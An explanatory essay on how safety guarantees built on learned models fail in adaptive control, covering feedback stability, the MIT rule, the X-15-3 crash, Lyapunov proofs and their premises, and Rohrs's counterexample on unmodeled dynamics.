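# Safety guarantees that depend on a learned model, and how they fail

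## What a guarantee based on a learned model claims

Control engineering makes physical systems, from furnaces to aircraft, do what people want by measuring their behaviour and correcting it. Much of it relies on proof. For example, before an autopilot flies, an engineer can often prove that it will keep the aircraft steady. The proof is about a model of the aircraft, which is a set of equations that predict how it moves. Sometimes the engineer derives these equations from physics. Where the physics is too complicated or changes too much, an algorithm can estimate them from data, and the guarantee then holds for the real aircraft only to the extent that the estimated equations are accurate.

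Engineers have worked with guarantees of this sort longest in adaptive control, where the controller adjusts itself from data while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field's motivation to the autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that a controller with constant settings might have worked in only a small part of the range. By the mid-1980s theorists had stability proofs for a large family of adaptive controllers, but they also knew that disturbances, or behaviour missing from the equations, could make these controllers fail. Some practitioners came to distrust the technology, and Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviewed the unexpected instabilities and judged the distrust warranted. Roboticists now offer similar guarantees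 for robots that learn, and some AI safety researchers propose them for AI systems that act through a world model, which predicts how the system's actions affect its environment.

### Feedback, and how it amplifies itself

A household thermostat compares the room's temperature with its dial setting and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold. The furnace warms the room, and when the thermostat detects that the room is warm enough, it turns the furnace off. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to a control textbook, defines a system as closed loop when its parts form such a cycle and open loop when something interrupts it. A heater on a timer is open loop. In the thermostat example, the furnace and the room are the plant, which is the real system being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, the rule that turns measurements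 and commands into inputs to the plant, and the dial setting is the reference signal.

Feedback works well even on a system whose properties are unknown. A thermostat can hold a draughty or a snug house at 20 degrees without any figure for the insulation. But feedback can also make a stable system unstable, usually because of delay. *Stability*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that a correction takes time to show up in the measured error, so a controller that reacts strongly tends to overcorrect. If the overcorrection is larger than the original error, the next one is larger still, and the swings grow until something in the hardware limits them. A public-address system howls for much the same reason when its microphone picks up the loudspeaker. According to Nave's *The Limitation of Feedback*, the howl is usually at the single pitch that the equipment and room together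 amplify most.

Like the single pitch, engineers' analysis of loops involves one frequency at a time. When a steady wave enters a linear plant (one where doubling the input doubles the output), a wave of the same frequency comes out, larger or smaller and somewhat late. The ratio of the output wave's size to the input wave's is the plant's gain at that frequency. The delay, measured as an angle with 360 degrees for a full cycle, is its phase lag. The plant's frequency response is its gain and phase lag at every frequency.

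An example from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how lag and gain combine. The plant has three identical sluggish stages in a row. After a sudden change of input, each stage covers about 63% of the distance to its new level in one second. Each stage halves a wave that completes a cycle every 3.6 seconds (1.73 radians per second) and delays it by 60 degrees. After three stages, the wave is an eighth of its original size and 180 degrees late, with peaks where the troughs were. The controller subtracts the measurement from the command, which inverts the wave again, so it returns to its starting point in step with itself. If the controller also multiplies the signal by 8, the wave returns at full size and sustains itself with no input, and if it multiplies by more than 8, the wave grows.

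The loop's poles lead to the same conclusion. Poles are numbers, computed from the loop's equations, that describe how the loop moves without outside input. A pole *p* contributes a term that varies with time *t* as *e^(pt)*. The term decays if the real part of *p* is negative and grows if it is positive. A nonzero imaginary part makes the term oscillate.

| Amplification | Poles of the closed loop | Effect of a small knock |
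|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 and −0.5 ± 0.87*i* | Dies away, shrinking about 40% a second |
| 8 | −3 and ±1.73*i* | Oscillates indefinitely at the same size |
| 64 | −5 and 1 ± 3.46*i* | Oscillates and grows 2.7-fold every second |

Designers leave margins between a loop's settings and its stability limit. FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis* describes these margins as the amount the loop's gain and phase can vary while the loop stays stable. With an amplification of 4, the three-stage loop would tolerate a doubling of its gain, or about 0.4 seconds of extra delay. A margin helps protect against an inaccurate model, but the engineer calculates its size from that model.

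### Adding a learner

Unlike the thermostat, an adaptive controller changes its own rule. In the textbook version, it does this in two steps. An identifier first estimates the plant's parameters from recorded inputs and outputs. A design step then computes a controller as if those estimates were the true values, a practice control theorists call certainty equivalence. Many designs follow the same logic but merge the steps, adjusting the controller's settings directly. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that estimating and controlling at the same time makes the mathematics strongly nonlinear, so the field has mostly aimed for a stable controller first and left optimality for later.

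A simulation in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows the appeal of adaptive control. Partway through the run, the damping of a simple mechanical system falls a hundredfold. The controller quickly retunes itself, and the output keeps following its reference signal.

A set of lecture notes, *Adaptive Control*, contains about the smallest example possible. Let *x* be the deviation that the controller must remove and *u* its input to the plant, and let the plant obey

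d*x*/d*t* = *θx* + *u*,

where *θ* is an unknown constant. If *θ* is positive, a deviation left alone grows exponentially. An engineer who knew *θ* could set *u* = −(*θ* + 1)*x*, which leaves d*x*/d*t* = −*x*, and the deviation would die away. The adaptive controller uses an estimate *θ̂* in place of *θ* and raises it at the rate *x*². While a deviation persists, the correction keeps getting stronger, and eventually it wins. A Lyapunov proof, which tracks an energy-like quantity that can never increase, establishes that *x* goes to zero for every value of *θ*, however large.

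The proof does not guarantee that the estimate will reach the true value of *θ*, and the controller can bring the deviation *x* to zero even when it doesn't. Suppose *θ* is 2 and the estimate starts at 0. If *x* starts at 1, it rises to 1.41 and then falls to zero, while the estimate settles at 2.41. If *x* starts at 3, it also ends at zero, but the estimate settles at 4.16.

### Premises and proof

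Written out in full, the guarantee for this small plant begins with "if". If the plant obeys that equation exactly, for some constant *θ*, and nothing else pushes on it, then the deviation goes to zero. The equations that result from all possible values of *θ* form the model class, the set of descriptions that the learner is able to represent. Guarantees based on learned models generally share this shape:

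*If the plant belongs to model class M, and the disturbances belong to class D, then the system under this controller stays safe.*

"Safe" can mean several things. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), distinguishes constraints that the system always satisfies, constraints that it satisfies with at least a stated probability, and constraints that a penalty only encourages it to satisfy. A 99% guarantee allows for error in the model only if the error is of a kind that the premises describe. The remaining 1% does not include the chance that the plant lies outside *M*. According to the survey, any such assurance comes only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

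The guarantee depends on both premises. In the small example, *D* contains no disturbances. A constant push, however small, would keep *x* from quite reaching zero, so the estimate would grow forever. This would do little damage in this plant, which stays stable however strong the correction is. But in a three-stage loop like the one above, a correction that strengthened without limit would eventually cause growing oscillations.

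Published theorems have longer lists of premises. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989), in *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller*, list the "ideal" assumptions behind one family of results. The plant is linear, and its order is known (three for the three-stage plant). It is also minimum phase, a technical condition without which the controller's own commands can grow without bound. The disturbance is random noise with specified statistics. They then ask whether small violations of these assumptions lead to drastically different behaviour, a question that had come to trouble the field. The theorems don't answer it, because a proof that covers every plant in *M* implies nothing about a plant just outside it.

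Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s over program verification, the practice of proving that software meets its specification. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The radar was reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not predicted. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification did not account for the moon. Smith argues that proofs deal with the relation between a program and a model of the world, and that no comparable theory covers the relation between the model and the world itself, where the program acts.

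The philosopher James Fetzer went further in 1988, arguing in *Program verification* that only algorithms, as logical structures, can be subjects of deductive proof, so verification could never completely guarantee how a program performs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this refutes only the view that verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models, and they use those models to predict eclipses. Engineers still test seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel. Among other things, they test code that the proof assumes is correct and check whether the interface is what anyone intended. Paulson also cites a paper on C compilers that reports bugs in the unverified parts of one compiler, CompCert, and concludes that the evidence so far suggests bugs do not turn up in verified code.

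Paulson has the stronger argument. A sound proof removes one source of failure and leaves a list of premises for engineers to check by other means. That checking is harder with a learned model because an algorithm derives some of the premises from data, sometimes while the system is running, and no engineer reviews each new one.

### How a premise comes to be false

There are three main ways for this to happen, and they call for different remedies.

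The truth may lie outside the model class. Suppose an engineer models the three-stage plant as having two stages. A two-stage loop is provably stable at every positive amplification, so the engineer chooses 20, but the real loop oscillates with growing swings. More data will not help, because no model in the class has a third stage. Control theorists call the behaviour that a model omits unmodeled dynamics, and Annaswamy and Fradkov note that designers sometimes omit it deliberately to keep the computation simple. The standard adaptive proofs include a "matching assumption" that some ideal controller setting would make the plant behave exactly as desired. Vernade and colleagues compare it to the assumption in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains a system by reward) that the class of policies being considered contains an optimal one.

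A designer can accept that the model is wrong and bound its error instead, so that the guarantee depends on *D* being right rather than *M*. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the tradeoff in choosing this bound. A loose bound leaves the robot little freedom to learn or work, but a bound too tight to contain the actual error can void every safety guarantee, because the controller may be unable to keep the robot inside the region calculated to be safe.

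Even when the class contains the true model, the data may not identify it. For a slow wave of 0.1 radians per second, the plant with three one-second stages and a plant with two 1.5-second stages both have a gain of about 0.98 and a phase lag of 17 degrees. At 1.73 radians per second their gains are still close, but the three-stage plant lags by 180 degrees and the two-stage plant by 138, and that difference decides whether the loop can go unstable. A learner that has recorded only slow commands, with a little measurement noise, has no good reason to prefer either model. The usual remedy is persistent excitation, which means varying the signals enough to determine every parameter.

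A model can also be accurate everywhere it has been tested and fail elsewhere. The two-stage description is good enough for slow, gentle control. If an engineer relies on it and raises the amplification, the loop becomes faster, and its stability then depends on frequencies that the tests never covered. The design change itself moves the plant outside the conditions in which the model was known to be accurate. Anderson lists this among the failures of adaptive control: an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and the adaptive algorithm may propose one outside that range. This is an old worry in science, and Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that with every empirical law "one does not know its limitations".

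### Fixed models and models that keep learning

Some systems learn their model before deployment and then freeze it. The engineer can test the resulting controller and measure its margins, and the results hold as long as the plant and its surroundings stay the same. Robust control is the strictest form of this approach. Brunke and colleagues describe it as looking for one controller that works for every disturbance within a stated bound and leaving that controller unchanged afterwards.

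In online learning, the model changes during operation, so test results may stop applying. The controller that runs in the afternoon may not be the one that passed its tests in the morning. The controller also influences the data used to update it. A frozen controller influences the measurements too, but nothing learns from them. In an adaptive system, the controller's actions determine how the plant behaves, the identifier makes its estimate from records of that behaviour, and the estimate determines the next controller.

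Good control can therefore deprive the learner of information. In the small example, the estimate stops changing once *x* reaches zero, because a plant at rest gives no information about *θ*. The control theorist Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. A controller has to probe an uncertain plant to improve its estimate, but it also has to act cautiously to keep the plant stable, and too much of either interferes with the other. Reinforcement learning researchers study a closely related problem, the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. Vernade and colleagues count it as an achievement of adaptive control that many of its controllers follow their reference signals well without persistent excitation, learning only as much as the task needs. This is an achievement when the plant belongs to the model class, but otherwise such limited learning can leave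 a wrong estimate in place until the conditions change.

The estimate determines the controller, the controller affects the data, and the data are used to update the estimate. This forms a second feedback loop around the ordinary one. The second loop has delays and its own gain, called the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the parameters change. The MIT rule, an adjustment rule from 1958, moved each controller parameter in whatever direction reduced the current error. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, it could become unstable, especially when there was enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

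## The stability proofs of the 1970s and their premises

### The MIT rule as gradient descent

The MIT rule is a form of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The engineer writes a reference model, a set of equations for how the plant should respond to commands, and the controller runs this model alongside the plant. The tracking error *e* is the plant's output *y* minus the reference model's output *yₘ*. To reduce *e*², the rule changes each controller setting at a rate proportional to the slope of *e*² with respect to that setting.

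Suppose the engineer knows everything about a plant except *kₚ*, which sets how strongly it responds to its input *u*:

d²*y*/d*t*² + *a* d*y*/d*t* + *by* = *kₚu*.

The reference model has the same *a* and *b*, with a gain *kₘ* that the engineer chooses. The controller multiplies the reference signal *r* by an adjustable number *k*, whose ideal value is *kₘ*/*kₚ*. A small change in *k* eventually changes the output by an amount proportional to *yₘ*, so the MIT rule becomes

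d*k*/d*t* = −*g* · *e* · *yₘ*,

where *g* is the adaptation gain.

Now hold the command at a constant *R*. The reference model settles at *yₘ* = *kₘR*/*b*, and the plant and the rule form a loop. At a frequency of √*b* radians per second, the plant delays a wave by 90 degrees. The rule adds up the error over time, which delays the wave by another 90. As in the three-stage loop, a wave that is 180 degrees late returns in step with itself and grows if the loop amplifies it. That happens once

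*g* · *kₘ* · *kₚ* · *R*² / *b* > *ab*.

The command is squared because it enters the loop twice. It multiplies *k* on the way to the plant, and it sets the size of *yₘ*, which multiplies the error. Doubling the command therefore quadruples the effective adaptation gain. With *a*, *b*, *kₘ* and *kₚ* all equal to 1 and *g* equal to 0.5, an oscillation shrinks by about 16% a second when the command is 1 but grows by about 19% a second when the command is 2. Testing only the smaller command would not have revealed the instability.

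However, the error takes time to respond to a change in *k*. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two cases. If the error depends directly on the current parameters, as in ordinary regression, the gradient gives a suitable rule for updating them. If the parameters affect the error through a dynamic system, control theorists start from stability instead.

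Few adaptive controllers of the 1950s and 1960s had stability proofs. The lecture notes *Adaptive Control* call this period the "brave era" and describe its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!"

### The X-15-3 crash

The era's best-known accident involved a different adjustment rule. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew above 350,000 feet and exceeded six times the speed of sound. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the near-vacuum at the top of a flight and a powerful effect a few minutes later in dense air. Two of the three aircraft had conventional fixed-gain controllers. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

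NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 controller raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A "gain changer" then kept the oscillation below a preset size. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, because the oscillation indicated how much gain the aircraft could take. The system flew 65 times with few failures, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere.

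But the gain was often wrong. During re-entry the air thickened and the gain should have fallen, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the drop. Large or rapid commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, which led the gain changer to raise the gain past the critical value. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

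On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the timeline. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5. Adams radioed that he was in a spin. About half a minute later, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of fixed size, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

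Investigators and control theorists have disagreed about how much of this to blame on the MH-96 controller. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the boost or the experiments. They attribute the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, and they think ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when they saw clear signs of malfunction. But they attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillating control surfaces, and they think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

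According to NASA's slightly different 1971 account of the last seconds, the saturated controller stopped damping the motions left over from the spin, which then overloaded the airframe. NASA (2015), summarizing a later review, wrote only that the control system "contributed". Engineers had considered the limit cycle benign on its own, but it became deadly in combination with other failures. The reviewers could explain the limit cycle with describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique that predates the X-15 and predicts when a nonlinear loop will oscillate. One of them, Jeb Orr, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

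Adaptive control researchers tend to blame the controller more. A slide by the control theorist Naira Hovakimyan attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the crash in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They had no recorded flight data, so they modeled the aircraft and the MH-96 from published descriptions. Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, they removed 80% of the effectiveness of one tail surface to represent the electrical fault. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak and developed the limit cycle, but unlike the real one, it never recovered from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, it completed the same maneuver. They concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

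That conclusion is too strong. The new controller's equations already include an unknown loss of control effectiveness, so its model class could represent the simulated fault. The real fault also disrupted the instruments that Adams was flying by. The evidence better supports the view that the MH-96 probably removed the last chance of surviving the accident but did not start it. Calling the MH-96 "stable" is also generous, since it was designed to operate on the edge of oscillation and had no stability proof. As of 2014, the crash was still the only fatal accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

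### A proof for a first-order plant

In the 1970s theorists reversed the order of work. They first chose *V*, the energy-like quantity of a Lyapunov proof, and then looked for an update law under which it could never rise. The standard example is a plant with one state,

d*y*/d*t* = *ay* + *bu*,

where *a* and *b* are now unknown constants and *b* is not zero. The reference model is

d*yₘ*/d*t* = −*aₘyₘ* + *bₘr*,

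with *aₘ* positive so that it is stable. The controller has two adjustable settings:

*u* = *k₁y* + *k₂r*.

If the engineer knew the plant, the settings *K₁* = −(*a* + *aₘ*)/*b* and *K₂* = *bₘ*/*b* would make it behave exactly like the reference model. The engineer cannot calculate them, but the proof only needs them to exist. Write *δ₁* = *k₁* − *K₁* and *δ₂* = *k₂* − *K₂* for the distances between the actual and ideal settings. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives the error equation:

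d*e*/d*t* = −*aₘe* + *b*(*δ₁y* + *δ₂r*).

With ideal settings the bracket vanishes and the error dies away by itself. Otherwise the mismatch keeps driving it. The Lyapunov function combines the error with the mismatch:

*V* = ½*e*² + (|*b*|/2*g*)(*δ₁*² + *δ₂*²).

Its rate of change is

d*V*/d*t* = −*aₘe*² + *δ₁*[*b e y* + (|*b*|/*g*) d*k₁*/d*t*] + *δ₂*[*b e r* + (|*b*|/*g*) d*k₂*/d*t*].

The controller can't measure *δ₁* or *δ₂*, so the only safe choice is an update law that makes both square brackets zero. Let sgn(*b*) be +1 if *b* is positive and −1 if it is negative. The law is then

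d*k₁*/d*t* = −*g* · sgn(*b*) · *e* · *y*,

d*k₂*/d*t* = −*g* · sgn(*b*) · *e* · *r*,

and what remains is

d*V*/d*t* = −*aₘe*².

Since *V* never rises, the error and both settings stay within limits fixed at the start. A bounded command keeps *yₘ* bounded, so *y* and *u* are bounded too, and the loop is stable. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the total of *aₘe*² over all future time cannot exceed the initial *V*. The error can't change arbitrarily fast, which rules out an endless series of ever-narrower spikes. Barbalat's lemma then implies that *e* goes to zero.

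The Lyapunov law closely resembles the MIT rule. For this plant, according to *Adaptive Control*, both multiply the error by *y* and *r*, but the MIT rule first passes *y* and *r* through a filter that delays them. The Lyapunov law's guarantee holds for every adaptation gain and every bounded command, whereas the MIT rule in the second-order example could go unstable when the command doubled.

### What the proof leaves open

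The final expression for d*V*/d*t* contains no *δ*, so the settings can settle at wrong values, as the estimate of *θ* did in the smaller example. Suppose *a* = *b* = 1, *aₘ* = *bₘ* = 2 and the command stays at 1. The ideal settings are −3 and 2, but settings of −2 and 1 also hold the output at 1, so nothing in the data corrects them. When the command next changes, the plant responds at half the intended speed and an error reappears. Only persistent excitation makes the settings converge to their ideal values.

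The proof also doesn't rule out large errors early on. In the same example, if both settings and the error start at zero, the initial *V* is 13/(2*g*), so the error cannot exceed √(13/*g*). With *g* = 1, that limit is 3.6 for a command of 1. The theorem would still hold if an aircraft strayed that far from its reference model, even though the pilot might not survive. The theorem also gives no time by which the error must be small.

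Raising *g* to 100 cuts the limit to 0.36, and in the theorem's idealized plant this faster adaptation has no drawback. But Hovakimyan lists, among the lessons of later US Air Force flight programs, that fast adaptation caused high-frequency oscillations in the control signal and reduced the loop's tolerance to delay.

### Relative degree and the 90-degree limit

The proof covers only a plant with one state. If an engineer applies the same law, d*k*/d*t* = −*g* · *e* · *R*, to the second-order plant from the MIT example, the loop is again unstable under a constant command once *g* · *kₚ* · *R*² exceeds *ab*. Removing the filter does not prevent this, because the plant itself has too much lag.

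The relevant property is the plant's relative degree, which is its number of poles minus its number of zeros. A linear plant's response can be written as a ratio of two polynomials. The poles are the roots of the denominator, and the zeros are the roots of the numerator. If the poles and zeros are stable, the plant's lag approaches 90 degrees per unit of relative degree as the input wave gets faster. The first-order plant has a relative degree of one, the second-order plant two, and the three-stage plant three.

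In the error equation, the mismatch signal *δ₁y* + *δ₂r* affects *e* through a first-order lag with the response *b*/(*s* + *aₘ*), where *s* is the variable of those polynomials. In general, the lag is replaced by some linear system *W*, which the proofs require to be strictly positive real. This means that *W* is stable, shifts the phase of a wave by less than 90 degrees in either direction at every frequency, and meets a technical condition at very high frequencies. A first-order lag qualifies because its phase lag approaches 90 degrees but never reaches it.

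The case of constant signals shows why the limit is 90 degrees. The update law integrates, which adds 90 degrees of lag. If *W* always adds less than 90 degrees, the total lag stays below 180 degrees and no wave can return in step with itself, however large the adaptation gain.

When the signals change over time, the proof has to track a kind of energy. In the first-order example, the update law can add to the error's share of *V* only what it takes from the mismatch's share, so it can never add more than the mismatch's initial share. A strictly positive real *W* dissipates energy, so the exchange eventually dies down.

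In the general Lyapunov proof, when *W* has several internal states, *V* needs a weighted sum of their squares and products. The mismatch terms in d*V*/d*t* could then depend on states that the controller can't observe, but the update law can use only the measured error. Gaudio and colleagues use the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma here. If *W* is strictly positive real, the lemma guarantees a weighting under which those terms depend on the internal states only through the measured error, so the update law can cancel them.

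Designers make *W* strictly positive real by choosing a suitable reference model, but the plant limits their choice. No ordinary feedback controller can give the closed loop a lower relative degree than the plant has, so a plant with a relative degree of two cannot match a first-order reference model. For such plants, theorists changed the error signal. Monopoli's "augmented error", from 1974, removes the effect of the extra lag by adding a correction, computed from other signals in the loop, to the measured error. The designer must know how much lag to remove to compute this correction. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) treat knowing the relative degree as equivalent to being able to construct a positive real error system, and they say all the stability proofs had relied on such a system.

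### The premises of the general theorems

In *Towards a Unified Theory of Parameter Adaptive Control*, Morse (1990) lists four classical assumptions about the plant: stable zeros, a known relative degree, a gain of known sign, and a known upper bound on its order. According to Morse, the first algorithm proved to stabilize every plant that satisfies these assumptions dates from 1978. The theorems also assumed that the plant was linear with constant parameters, and Rohrs and colleagues point out that the theorems left out disturbances and unmodeled dynamics.

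| Premise | Step that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Linear plant with constant parameters | The ideal settings are fixed, so the mismatch changes only when the controller's settings do |
| Known bound on the plant's order | The controller has enough adjustable settings for some choice of them to match the reference model |
| Stable zeros | A bounded output implies a bounded input |
| Known sign of the gain | The update law cancels the mismatch terms in d*V*/d*t* |
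| Known relative degree | The designer can make *W* strictly positive real |
| No disturbances or unmodeled dynamics | Mismatch is the only thing driving the error |

The bound on the plant's order determines how many adjustable settings the controller has before adaptation starts. A controller for a plant of order *n* typically has 2*n* settings, so the first-order example has two. If the plant's order is higher than the bound, there may be no ideal settings, in which case the distance *V* is supposed to measure is undefined.

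Stable zeros, which make a plant minimum phase, matter because a controller that matches the reference model has to cancel the plant's zeros. The first-order plant has no zeros, and its input is bounded whenever *y* and *r* are. But a plant with a zero at +1 can receive an input that grows as *e^t* without any trace of it appearing in the output. The tracking error could then go to zero while the commands to the actuators grew without limit.

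A wrong sign for *b* reverses the update law, so the mismatch terms double instead of cancelling and the updates reinforce the controller's errors. Morse gives a subtler example, in which a controller estimates *a* and *b* and uses the estimates to adjust its feedback. If the estimate of *a* is correct but the estimate of *b* and the feedback setting are both zero, the controller applies no input. The error in *b* then has no effect on the predictions, and adaptation stops because there is no prediction error. If *a* is positive, the output grows exponentially while the model predicts it correctly at every moment. Morse removes this resting point by adding a term to the update law, but the term requires knowing the sign of *b*.

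The effect of a disturbance is visible in the Lyapunov calculation. If an outside signal *d* enters the error equation, the result becomes

d*V*/d*t* = −*aₘe*² + *ed*.

When *e* is smaller than *d*/*aₘ* and has the same sign, *V* can rise. The proof then no longer rules out drift in the settings, even though tracking looks good.

The discrete-time theorems, for controllers that act at regular sampling instants, have similar premises. According to *Adaptive Control*, a 1980 result by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines assumes that the plant's zeros are stable and that the designer knows its delay in samples, upper bounds on the orders of its polynomials and the sign of its leading gain. Rohrs and colleagues note that the delay must be exactly a whole number of sampling periods.

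None of these theorems would have covered the X-15. Its parameters changed rapidly during re-entry, which adds a term to d*V*/d*t* that the update law does not cancel. Its control surfaces had a speed limit, which a linear plant does not, and the arcing motor introduced a disturbance.

Theorists weakened several premises during the 1980s, and in 1990 Morse wrote that they had relaxed the classical assumptions "very much further". Some of the newer algorithms step through a fixed list of controller settings and use the data only to decide when to move to the next one. Morse thought these algorithms applied more broadly than gradient-like rules. He expected gradient-like rules to perform far better where they did apply, although nobody had clearly demonstrated this.

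Relative degree is the hardest premise to defend, because it concerns the plant's fastest behaviour, where engineers' models are least accurate. Adding an actuator with a time constant of 0.02 seconds to the first-order lag with *aₘ* = 2 makes little difference at low frequencies. Above 10 radians per second, though, the combined phase lag exceeds 90 degrees, so *W* is no longer strictly positive real. Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical plant has such unmodeled dynamics at high enough frequencies, and showed in simulation that they could destabilize controllers that had been proved stable.

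## Rohrs's counterexample: fast dynamics the model leaves out

Charles Rohrs did these simulations as a doctoral student at MIT. One of his supervisors, Lena Valavani, had co-written one of the stability proofs that the simulations called into question. They presented the work with Michael Athans and Gunter Stein at a conference in December 1982. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) draws a harsher conclusion than the 1985 journal version. Control theorists call the example Rohrs's counterexample. It is consistent with the theorems, because the plant violates their premises, but it shows that even a slight violation can do serious harm.

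### The plant and the runs

The designer assumes a first-order plant with the response 2/(*s* + 1). The real plant has the response

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

The extra factor has two poles, at −15 ± 2*i*, about fifteen times as fast as the pole the designer knows about. At 1 radian per second, the factor shrinks the output by 0.4% and adds 7.5 degrees of lag. An engineer who tested the plant with slow signals would have little reason to suspect it was there.

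The reference model is 3/(*s* + 3), and the controller applies *u* = *k_y y* + *k_r r*. The gains follow the Lyapunov law for a first-order plant, with an adaptation gain of 1:

d*k_y*/d*t* = −*e* · *y*,  d*k_r*/d*t* = −*e* · *r*.

If the designer's model were right, the ideal gains would be −1 and 1.5. The runs start at −0.65 and 1.14.

Suppose first that the controller never adapts. The poles of the closed loop are then the roots of

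*s*³ + 31*s*² + 259*s* + 229(1 + 2|*k_y*|),

with *k_y* negative. A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here that product is 31 × 259 = 8,029, so the loop stays stable until |*k_y*| passes about 17. The starting gain could grow 26-fold before anything went wrong, and the designer's "ideal" gain of −1 could grow 17-fold. A fixed controller designed from this wrong model would therefore work, with a generous margin.

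Rohrs and colleagues then let the gains adapt. They added each disturbance to the plant's output, so that the controller received the sum.

| Command *r* | Disturbance | Result | Time covered by the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable | 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability seen | 20 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable | 72 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Unstable | 560 s |
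| 0 | 3.0, constant | Unstable | 1,120 s |

Each failure occurs within the time its plot covers. In the last two, the output first settled into what looked like a steady state, so an operator watching only the output would have seen minutes of acceptable behaviour.

### Infinite gain

Rohrs and his colleagues traced all of these failures to a property of the update law they called infinite gain. They measured a signal's size over a run as the square root of the sum of its squares over time. A component's gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size, over every input and every length of run. If no finite number bounds that ratio, the gain is infinite. An integrator, which adds up its input over time, has infinite gain because a constant input makes its output grow without limit.

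An update law multiplies the error by a signal in the loop, integrates the product to get a controller gain, and multiplies that gain by the same signal to get part of the plant's input. Let the signal be *b* + *c* sin *ωt* and the error *a* sin(*ωt* + *φ*). The product of two waves of the same frequency has a constant part, here ½*ac* cos *φ*, unless the waves are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. Integrating that constant for *T* seconds moves the controller gain by ½*acT* cos *φ*. Multiplying the gain by the signal then produces a wave of frequency *ω* whose amplitude also grows in proportion to *T*. Over a run of length *T*, the size of the error grows as √*T* and the size of the update law's output as *T*^1.5, so the ratio of output to error has no upper limit.

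An ordinary integrator has infinite gain only for constant signals. The multiplication converts a wave of any frequency into a constant, so the two together have infinite gain at every frequency.

In his 1982 thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs argued that adaptive algorithms generally contain a component of this kind. A learner has to compare the error with other signals to determine which way to move a parameter. It also needs an integrator to hold the parameter still once the error is gone. He found the same structure in four families of continuous-time algorithms and three families of discrete-time ones.

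Infinite gain alone does not make a loop unstable. The update law has infinite gain even with the designer's ideal plant, but there the rest of the loop is positive real, so the loop stays stable however high the gain. Positive realness is a condition on phase, however, and Rohrs and his coauthors point out that at high frequencies an engineer typically knows only an upper limit on how strongly the plant responds, not its phase.

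### Phase reversal at 16.1 radians per second

At √259 (about 16.1) radians per second, the modeled part of the plant delays a wave by 86 degrees and the extra factor delays it by another 94, so the wave comes out upside down. This reversal happens at the same frequency for every feedback gain below 17, because *k_y* appears only in the last term of the cubic.

In the first run, the command contains a wave at exactly this frequency. The plant's output is low when the command is high, so the product *e* · *r* is negative on average, and the update law raises *k_r*. This would be sensible for a plant in the designer's model class, where an output that is too low when the command is high suggests that *k_r* is too small. On the real plant, a larger *k_r* makes the upside-down wave in the output larger, so *k_r* rises even faster.

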